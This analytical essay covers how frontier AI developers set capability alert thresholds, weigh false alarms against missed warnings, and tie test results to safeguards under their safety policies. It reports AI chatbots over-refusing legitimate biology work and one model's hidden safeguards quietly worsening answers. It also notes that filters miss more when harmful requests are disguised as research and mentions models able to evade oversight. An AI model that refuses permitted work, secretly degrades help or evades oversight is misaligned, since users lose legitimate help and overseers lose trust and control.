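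In an invented example, a model's ability doubles every 4 months. The developer tests every 3 months, needs 1 month to get results and then needs 4 months to build safeguards. In the worst case, the model falls just short of the alert threshold on the day of a test, and the safeguards aren't working until 8 months later (3 + 1 + 4). Ability doubles twice in that time, so the alert threshold must be set at a quarter of the dangerous level.

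If testers bring out only half of a model's real ability, a model at a quarter of the dangerous level will appear to be at an eighth. The alarm must then go off at a measured eighth. In general,

*A* = *e* × *L* × 2^(−(*i* + *r* + *s*)/*D*),

where

- *A* is the alert threshold, as a test score;
- *L* is the dangerous level;
- *e* is the share of the model's ability that testers bring out;
- *i*, *r* and *s* are the months between tests, until results and until safeguards are ready;
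- *D* is the doubling time in months.

| Change to the example | Alarm, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Test every month | 35% |
| Prepare safeguards in advance, so that one month of work remains | 42% |
| Testers bring out half the ability | 12.5% |
| Ability doubles every 2 months | 6% |

Preparing safeguards a month faster helps as much as finishing testing a month faster, and there is usually more time to save on safeguards. Faster progress is the most damaging change here. If the doubling time halves, the buffer has to grow from fourfold to sixteenfold.

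The calculation assumes that the developer knows the growth rate and that ability grows smoothly, but these assumptions often fail. METR's two doubling times for the time horizon, 7 months and 3.6 months, would put the alarm at 45 and 21 percent of the dangerous level, respectively. And when a developer trains a new model, ability may jump from below the alarm to above the dangerous level.

The calculation also assumes that ability can be measured on a scale where a quarter of a given level is meaningful. This is true of a time horizon, which is measured in hours of work. But a score of 60 percent on a virology test can't double, and nobody knows what a quarter of "can help a novice make a virus" would be. For such abilities, a developer has to rely on experts' judgement about how many model generations away the danger is.

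The share of a model's ability that testers bring out may also change. A better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one type of software flaw about fourteenfold. A gap that size would be several times larger than the buffer in the example.

Slow tests can make a useful alarm impossible. If results take 12 months, as they might for a laboratory trial, the total delay is 19 months and the alarm must be set below 4 percent of the dangerous level. Almost every model would set it off, so the choice of threshold must also take into account the consequences of false alarms.

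Finally, the example assumes that the developer can't stop the danger from arriving. A developer willing to hold a model back until its safeguards work needs a much smaller buffer against misuse by the public, and the early alarm mostly helps it avoid a delay. Holding the model back doesn't help if thieves steal the model's files, if the risk comes from using the model inside the company, or if a competitor releases an equally capable model first.

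### Google's alerts

Google DeepMind has used this approach since 2024. When it announced its first framework, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical capability level, its name for a capability threshold (Google DeepMind, 2024). In the current framework, Google sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, mainly in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment.

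That purpose is narrower than the one in the example. There, the wait for the next test and its results takes 4 months, which alone would put the alarm at half the dangerous level. Building the safeguards takes another 4 months and lowers the alarm to a quarter of that level. Google says it may apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, but its definition of the alert doesn't include the time needed to build them. The framework also gives no figures for the buffer or for the interval between tests, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough.

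#### Gemini 2.5 Pro and after

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the model crossed the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1", which concerns help to human attackers, but did not reach the critical level itself. It also stayed below a separate critical level for hacking by the model on its own. For the uplift level, Google used challenges that measured skill at scouting a target, building tools, using them, and avoiding detection.

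The public could not have known about the alert at launch. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released the model without its safety report, which critics saw as a breach of promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. An internal alert can still prompt a company to start work on its own safeguards, but it gives no lead time to governments, operators of likely targets or other developers who haven't heard about it.

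Under the framework then in force, an alert led to a response plan. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* says most such plans would centre on protecting the model's files and safeguards on its use, such as filtering and detecting misuse. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert level for hacking but not the critical level, and its safeguards stayed active, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and policies.

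It is unclear whether the original alert was a success. Later models stayed below the critical level, but that doesn't make it a false alarm, because a buffer is supposed to leave room between the alert and the danger. However, once one model after another triggers the alert, it no longer distinguishes between them. Google then needs either a second alert closer to the danger or a test for whether a model has reached the critical level.

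#### Moving the alarm

The 2026 framework lets Google adjust its alert thresholds, or test more often, if faster progress makes the buffer too small. Google may also update a threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

The second permission is reasonable when a threshold was badly set. If a model can do very well on a set of hacking exercises and still be useless against a defended network, the developer should replace the exercises. But the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides that the threshold was too low, all when it would like to release the model. The framework contains no promise to publish the old threshold, the new one and the reasons for the change. Publishing them would take little effort and would let outsiders judge whether the change was justified.

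#### The framework applied to Gemini 4

Version 3.1 also introduced *tracked capability levels*, for abilities that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. Unlike alert thresholds, which concern a severe danger that may arrive soon, these levels concern a smaller danger that is already present. Google has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

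In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assessed the model against both kinds of level for weapons and loss of control, but only against critical levels for hacking and manipulation. It found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some of the work. The model therefore had not reached the research-acceleration level, which requires substantially faster progress.

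Google still limited access to its new models. On 30 September it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). A month later it gave Gemini 4 Carbon first to people who defend computer systems (*Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, Constantin, 2026). Google's framework treats small, private releases as potentially much less risky than public ones. A limited release can therefore replace part of the buffer, because it gives defenders time with a model before most attackers can use it.

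### How exact should a threshold be?

Karnofsky complained in 2024 that companies' thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. Google's threshold referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop biological threats, and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance". The vague wording did little harm while models failed easy tests, because a model that can't answer basic questions about weapons is below the threshold on any interpretation. Once models pass those tests, the result depends on what "significantly" means, and a company that wants to release a model can choose an interpretation that puts the model below the threshold.

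It is also hard to say what would prove that a model has reached OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "high" level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model may write code far faster than any such engineer but need help that the engineer wouldn't, and OpenAI is free to decide how much each counts.

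The same framework's "critical" level is more exact. One way to reach it is to make a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The threshold is clearer because it measures progress that has already happened, but for the same reason it can't give early warning.

Vague wording also has advantages. It lets evaluators consider evidence that nobody foresaw, such as a new software tool that makes up for a model's weakness. An exact threshold can also measure the wrong thing. If a policy had set the threshold at outscoring nine in ten expert virologists on a written test, OpenAI's o3 would have crossed it in April 2025. But the wet-lab trial that summer found that models of that generation gave novices no detectable benefit on the core tasks.

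Exact numbers also go out of date. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 14 of the 45 participants said that technical progress would quickly make computing thresholds obsolete. One warned that a threshold would subject too many models to scrutiny if set too low and have no practical effect if set too high. The EU's computing threshold and the one in the rescinded 2023 US order differed by a factor of ten. Developers can also train models to pass a test once they know the passing score.

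People can still dispute whether a numerical threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of research, but the company could still write "less than a factor of 2" when a leading indicator stood at 1.97. The experts in the survey seem to have recognized this problem. They most wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, yet almost a third were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical, the highest neutral share for any statement.

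Intermediate levels can lower the stakes of each judgement. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, starts with an inexpensive check of general ability, then sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the thresholds for hazardous abilities. Google's tracked level for weapons, added in April 2026, does something similar for biology by calling for proportionate safeguards before a model could help cause a catastrophe. When crossing a threshold adds only a modest cost, a company has less reason to deny having crossed it, and a mistake does less harm.

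But more levels also mean more boundaries to argue over, and the boundary of Google's new level is unclear. A model reaches that level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a "material risk" of an attack with significant harm, but the framework gives no number of deaths or dollars for "significant" or "severe". Evidence from biology could make intermediate levels more concrete. A model might reach a first level when novices who use it do much better on difficult written tasks, and a higher level when they get measurably further in a laboratory than novices without it. Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that models have already passed the first level, while the wet-lab trial gives only weak signs that they have reached the second.

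The best compromise is to combine a fairly general description of the danger with an exact alert threshold. The description has to remain valid as models and tools change, but it must state how much harm it means. The threshold should be a specific score on a specific test, published before the test takes place. It will go out of date sooner than the description, but a developer can replace it without redefining the danger, and outsiders can see when the threshold changes.

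## What false alarms and missed warnings cost

An exact alert threshold makes it clear when an alarm has gone off, but someone still has to choose the score that triggers it. If the score is low, safe models will set off the alarm, and if it is high, dangerous models will not. The best choice depends on how often each mistake happens and how serious its consequences are.

### Two kinds of mistake

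Signal detection theory is the study of how to tell a real signal from noise. It grew out of work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft. Each decision has four possible outcomes: a hit (an alarm when the danger is real), a false alarm (an alarm when there is no danger), a miss (no alarm when the danger is real), and an "all clear" (no alarm when there is no danger).

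Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models and 5 percent of them are dangerous. The test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 percent of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous models (50) | Safe models (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 hits | 190 false alarms |
| No alarm | 5 misses | 760 all clears |

Of the 235 alarms, 45 are correct, or about 19 percent. Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a fairly good test gives about four false alarms for every correct one. A pass is far more reliable, because only 5 of the 765 models that pass are dangerous.

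The developer can change the number of false alarms and missed warnings by moving the score that triggers the alarm. But the scores of safe and dangerous models overlap. A safe model may score high because it trained on similar questions, and a dangerous one may score low because the testers used poor tools. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. To reduce both mistakes at once, the developer needs a better test.

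### When to act on an alarm

The cost-loss rule says when a precaution is worth taking. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of the precaution, and *L* the loss that the precaution averts if the danger is real. The precaution costs *C* for certain and saves *p* × *L* on average, so it is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

In the example, *p* is 19 percent after an alarm. If the precaution causes a loss of 1 and averts a loss of 20, the developer should act whenever *p* is above 5 percent, so it should act here even though about four in five alarms are false. If the precaution averts a loss of only 4, *p* has to be above 25 percent, so the developer should not act.

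The rule also helps to choose the threshold. The next table shows the total cost of precautions and missed dangers across all 1,000 models, assuming that the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width.

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Alarms that are right | Total cost if *L* = 20 | Total cost if *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 58% | 8% | 611 | 603 |
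| 90% | 20% | 19% | 335 | 255 |
| 70% | 5.5% | 40% | 387 | 147 |
| 50% | 1.7% | 61% | 541 | 141 |
| None (no test, no precautions) | None | – | 1,000 | 200 |

The original threshold is the best of these when the loss is 20, and it cuts the total loss by two-thirds. When the loss is 4, acting on the same alarm is worse than having no test, and the developer does best with a threshold that misses half the dangerous models.

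The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows well. If only 1 percent of models are dangerous, about 4 percent of the same test's alarms are correct, and acting on one is no longer worthwhile even when the loss is 20.

Clean results can be weak evidence too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. The tester wants to know whether the model gives them once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44 percent chance. Cutting the odds tenfold would take about 4,600 prompts without a harmful answer.

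#### Several small steps

A developer can usually choose a partial response. Suppose that a full filter costs 1 and averts a loss of 4, while closer monitoring of users costs 0.2 and averts half of that loss. Monitoring is worthwhile once *p* passes 10 percent. The filter costs an extra 0.8 and averts a further loss of 2, so it is the better choice only above 40 percent, and at 19 percent the developer should monitor.

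Further testing often takes fewer resources than any other step. If a second test of the same quality also raises an alarm, the probability of danger rises from 19 to 52 percent, as long as the two tests' errors are unrelated. A second test that relies on the same poor tools as the first raises the probability much less.

#### When nobody knows the loss

The rule fails if the loss is infinite, because *C* / *L* is then zero and any probability of danger, however small, justifies any precaution. Testing becomes pointless, since no result could change the decision. The same reasoning could also justify releasing the model, because holding it back might delay a drug that would have stopped a pandemic. If that loss is infinite too, the rule can't be used to choose between releasing the model and holding it back.

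A loss that is merely unknown is easier to handle, because the developer can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the precaution. At a probability of 19 percent, the precaution is worthwhile if it averts a loss more than about five times its own cost. People who disagree widely about the damage from an epidemic may still agree that it is more than five times the cost of a month's delay.

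### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI meant its January 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats to serve as a tripwire, but it analysed the results with a method designed for a different purpose.

Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience took part, along with fifty students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. In sessions of up to five hours, each person worked on five written tasks covering stages from the first idea to the release of a pathogen. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

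GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI tested the differences for statistical significance separately for each task and group.

Twenty such comparisons at the usual 5 percent level will produce about one false positive on average, even if the model makes no difference. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. No difference was significant at the stricter threshold. In a footnote, the company added that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only thing tested.

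Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought this footnote undermined the paper. The correction guards against a researcher trying many comparisons and reporting whichever one is statistically significant. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and Marcus argued that it needed one test with no correction. He also pointed out that each group had only 25 people, too few to show that an effect was absent.

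In signal detection terms, the correction for multiple comparisons raises the threshold. Suppose a study is large enough to detect a real effect 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent level. With ten comparisons, the correction lowers the level to 0.5 percent and the chance of detection to about 46 percent. That reduction may be acceptable for keeping false claims out of scientific journals, but not for an alarm if misses do more harm than false alarms. In its own discussion, OpenAI called misses "potentially much more costly".

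Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He compared the experts' better results with GPT-4 on all five tasks to getting five tails in a row, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. He also highlighted the formulation task, on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score OpenAI considered worrying, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 17 percent of the time. His claim that even a tiny effect could be "world-changing" is close to the argument from infinite loss, which would rule out almost any model.

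A significant result would not have settled what to do either. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked whether researchers should look beyond significance in such studies. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the model had no effect, but the cost-loss rule requires the probability that the effect is large enough to be dangerous. OpenAI said nobody yet knew how large an effect would be dangerous. Its report gave a better reason for calm, which was that instructions for making biological threats were already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism was rare, so something other than a lack of information was probably holding attackers back.

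#### What later studies did differently

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to treat a miss as a worse mistake than a false alarm, which reverses the usual priorities of behavioural science. They recommend recruiting enough participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying. They also recommend reporting results both with and without statistical corrections, because a strict correction can hide a real risk.

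In the 2025 wet-lab trial, Hong and colleagues avoided part of the problem by registering one main outcome in advance. They also estimated the probability that models helped at all, which was 78 percent for the core tasks and 86 percent for a typical task. These probabilities are closer to what a decision-maker needs, though a developer would want the probability that models helped to a dangerous degree. Such estimates are especially useful when studies are small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that most studies of this kind will be too small to have much statistical power, in which case an alarm that required statistical significance would almost never go off.

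Amazon ran a much larger study of planning, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some worked with a model from the start, some worked without one, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

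The researchers set their main alarm rule before collecting data. To trigger the alarm, the model had to raise at least one score by at least 10 percent of the scale, the gain had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction, and both conditions had to hold for new and revised plans. Only the radiological results met the rule. Amazon then trained the model against the weaknesses the study had found, updated its filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer crossed the threshold.

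The 10 percent minimum prevents a trivial effect in a large study from triggering an alarm. The 0.88 points that GPT-4 added for experts in 2024 would have fallen just short of that minimum.

But the rule is still strict for an alarm. If a test of new plans and a test of revised plans would each detect a real danger 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will detect it only 64 percent of the time. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, such as avoiding the police, but not enough to meet the rule. Amazon also applied a looser rule, which required at least 10 percent of the sampled conversations to reach an expert's standard of instruction. The model met this rule in all four domains, so the result did not show where the danger was greatest.

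Gupta and colleagues distinguish a preliminary signal from a confirmed finding, which suggests using both kinds of rule. An uncorrected result could trigger more testing, and a result that meets the strict rule could trigger new safeguards.

### Do people stop responding?

The cost-loss rule treats each alarm separately, so it leaves out any harm that false alarms do by teaching people to ignore later warnings of real emergencies. Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most closely for tornadoes in the United States, where about 74 percent of warnings in the years before 2015 were false, according to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. The rate in the worked example, 81 percent, is similar.

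The economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false alarm rates in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of warnings that were false increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. Casualty figures don't show what people did, but Trainor and colleagues asked residents within a month of a storm whether they had taken shelter or other protective action. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done so.

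The same survey makes it less certain that residents had learned to distrust the warnings. If they had, they would probably have noticed the false ones. More than half of warnings in most areas were false, yet almost 65 percent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. These ratings also did not predict whether people took action. Counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect how people respond.

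Later work contradicts both studies. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that in the southeastern United States, neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Most earlier research on hurricanes and floods had also found no cry-wolf effect.

So the effect is plausible but unproven, and it is a poor reason to withhold a warning. Even by Simmons and Sutter's estimates, the Weather Service could not save lives just by moving its threshold, because less effective warning would cancel the gain from fewer false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters later adopted a higher threshold for warnings, with no change in their skill. They gave fewer false alarms,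 missed more storms and left people less time to take cover.

False alarms are expensive even if everyone keeps responding to them. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, worth $2.7 billion. Those warnings covered whole counties. Warnings drawn around a storm's expected path save much of that time because they exclude people who were never in danger.

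Bedside monitors in hospitals sound many alarms that need no action, and staff may start to respond slowly or turn down the volume, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. A nurse can hear more alarms in one shift than a household gets tornado warnings in years, so the nurse has far more chances to learn to discount them. Employees who review a chatbot's flagged conversations all day are probably in a similar position.

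AI companies also find it harder than tornado forecasters to learn from their mistakes. A forecaster soon knows whether a tornado touched down, but a company that blocks a suspicious user may never find out what the user intended. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations, but without knowing the scientists' intentions, nobody can say how many of the five were false alarms.

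### What precautions cost in AI

The most obvious precaution is to delay a release, as Google did when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public. During the delay, the developer loses revenue and every user waits, including the great majority who would never have asked about the dangerous subject that prompted it.

The harm from a filter's false alarms falls more heavily on a few people. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model because its tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company built a more precise filter. Anthropic expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

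In August Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent. People could now ask about laboratory results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. But the filter still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology. Anthropic said the retrained filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but its announcement gives no figure for misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better filter rather than a higher threshold for diverting requests.

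#### Averages hide the cost

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*), but a biologist might run into them every day. Refusals also affected test scores unevenly. When the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.1 to 74.9 percent, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Refusals on that scale also make it harder for outsiders to measure what a model can do.

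Companies differ widely in how much they block. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that described the same kind of task but named different proteins, one a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one that was either a toxin or from a tightly controlled organism. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

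The models that refused most often were not the best at telling hazardous requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's *J*, the share of hazardous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. The test in the worked example has a *J* of 0.7 (90 percent minus 20 percent). xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions. It refused more requests but was no better at spotting hazardous ones, so its extra refusals were false alarms.

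A high *J* shows that a model reacts to the organism, not that it recognises bad intentions, since legitimate scientists also work on dangerous microbes. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested for hidden threats and found that models refused a significant share of routine research but missed many disguised dangers. They tended to react to wording, so they could refuse a routine task with an alarming keyword but accept a hazard hidden in a protein file.

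#### Better filters and rare attackers

A better filter can reduce both false alarms and missed warnings. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that an existing filter cut the share of harmful answers from Google's Gemini from 50.7 to 7.4 percent, but also blocked 11.3 percent of harmless questions about proteins. A filter built for biology cut the share of harmful answers to at most 0.5 percent and blocked only 1 percent of the harmless questions. The biology filter's detection rate fell to 92 percent when attackers disguised their requests as legitimate research.

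Even a filter this good mostly blocks harmless questions. Suppose 100 of every million biology questions are malicious. The better filter would block 92 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 109 harmless questions for each malicious one. Under the cost-loss rule, this is worthwhile if letting one malicious question through does at least 110 times as much damage as blocking a question. That is easy to believe if the blocked question is about a student's homework, but if a laboratory loses months of work, it depends on how much the attacker would have gained.

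The attacker may gain little from one model's answer if another model will also give it. In September 2026, a researcher and a molecular biologist asked several models to explain a method for removing human cells from patient samples so that doctors can look for microbial DNA. According to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered. The biologist scored two of the open models' answers at 85 percent and Opus 5's at 75 percent. This was one question with one judge, but it illustrates a point about *L*: a refusal averts only the harm that the attacker couldn't have done with something else. Blocking is therefore easiest to justify for abilities that no freely available model has, and developers should reconsider a filter as other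 models gain the abilities it blocks.

#### Lost trust

Users could see Anthropic's biology filters, but Fable 5 also had hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported sharp criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the safeguards.

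The secrecy probably did more harm here than the false alarms. A researcher who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a worse answer may build on it. If a company loses trust this way, fewer people may also believe its next warning, although the tornado research gives no firm estimate of how much that would matter.

#### Who pays for each mistake

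A developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm itself, through lost sales and angry customers, but most victims of a missed danger will be people who never used its product. Suppose a precaution costs a company 1 and averts a loss of 20, of which the company would bear only a tenth. For the company, *L* is then 2, so it has reason to act only when the probability of danger exceeds 50 percent, while the threshold for society as a whole is 5 percent. At the 19 percent probability in the worked example, the precaution is worth taking for society but not for the company.

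A company can also block too much, and it will if its share of the blame for an attack is large enough and it ignores the harm its refusals do to patients. If its chatbot helped a bioterrorist, the company would face public blame, lawsuits and perhaps new laws, but a patient whose treatment came late because the chatbot refused to help a laboratory would probably never know the reason.

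## How safety policies tie findings to action

A company that would bear only part of the harm from a missed danger has reason to dismiss warnings that society would want it to act on. It can guard against this by promising in advance what it will do if a test result is bad. Frontier safety policies began as such promises, but the companies have since given themselves more room to decide case by case.

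### If-then commitments as first argued

An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place". It includes a promise to delay release or development if Y isn't ready. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and set it out in a September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting advice on such weapons, and must store the model's files where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A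 developer that can't do this should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once it saw warning signs.

People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still accept such a rule, because those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever come give up little beyond the cost of testing. Test designers can also use the rule to decide what to look for, and a company can time its hiring around the date when it expects to need the safeguards. The company can leave a safety buffer by acting when tests suggest the ability is near.

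Karnofsky also listed the approach's weaknesses. He expected that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He thought evaluators would probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. The approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Above all, he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, so he wanted regulators to adopt rules that had proved practical. Until then, a policy could include an escape clause that would let a developer stop complying if a rival without similar rules was close to building more capable models.

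### From test to decision in three policies

The current policies of the three leading developers differ most in what they require after a bad result. These policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, in force since July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company assesses risk | Every 3 to 6 months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | Before it releases a new frontier model | Before the first outside release, and again if abilities grow materially |
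| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows a crossing | Current safeguards stay or extend to more uses, and the company publishes its reasoning | Safeguards before release at the "high" level, and during development at "critical" | Safeguards and a written safety case before general release |
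| Effect of rivals' conduct | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Counts rivals' models when judging how much risk its own adds |

#### Testing

Each company runs most of its own tests. OpenAI starts with automated tests, some of which have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. A model that crosses one of these thresholds is examined more closely, much as with Google's alert thresholds.

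Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. For the acceleration of AI research, it may also judge whether a model has reached the threshold partly from its own progress, which it doesn't do for other dangers. An attacker might try harder than Google to bring out a model's weapons abilities, but Google doubts that anyone will try harder than its own researchers to speed up AI research.

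Anthropic's rules used to be more exact. Its 2023 policy required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in computing power between the models it had tested and the next threshold. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It said that frequent tests had left teams too little time to improve their methods, and that the science was not good enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. It also stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often.

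Anthropic had already struggled to follow the old rules. In their first year, according to its own review, it finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, which is believable for the models of 2024. But weak elicitation and a missing buffer are much more serious than a three-day delay, because either can make a warning come late.

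This record is evidence against fixing every detail of a policy's tests for years, but not against publishing an alert threshold before each round of testing.

#### Judging and responding

None of the three companies lets the testers, or anyone outside the company, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without the group. The board can reverse their decision.

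At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a risk report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

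OpenAI's policy sets the strictest written consequence. At its "critical" level, the company must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company did not say how much assurance its safeguards had to provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The term "safeguards" could cover a filter that stops nine attacks in ten or one that stops 999 in 1,000.

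If a model could help attackers, Google's policy requires safeguards on its use only before release outside the company. Google can keep developing the model and using it internally if the model's files are secure enough. In April 2026, Google raised the recommended level of security for such models to include protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. However, Google may accept a lower level that matches what other companies apply to similar models.

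All three policies therefore let a rival's conduct affect what the company must do. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding an ability that criminals can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described OpenAI's version of the clause, added in April 2025, as a sign of growing competitive pressure.

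Promises to halt development under certain conditions were once common. METR found them in eight of twelve company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards for more capable models. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that promise, and Anthropic gave three reasons for the change.

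The first was the zone of ambiguity, in which models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event, after which it could show governments and other companies its evidence and ask them to act too. It could still take precautions itself when the evidence was ambiguous, as it did with Claude Opus 4, but "we can't rule it out" was weak evidence for persuading anyone else.

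Anthropic also concluded that it could not by itself deliver the safeguards for its higher levels. The top step of RAND's five-step security scale for model files is meant to stop the most capable states when theft is a priority for them. RAND says reaching this step is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

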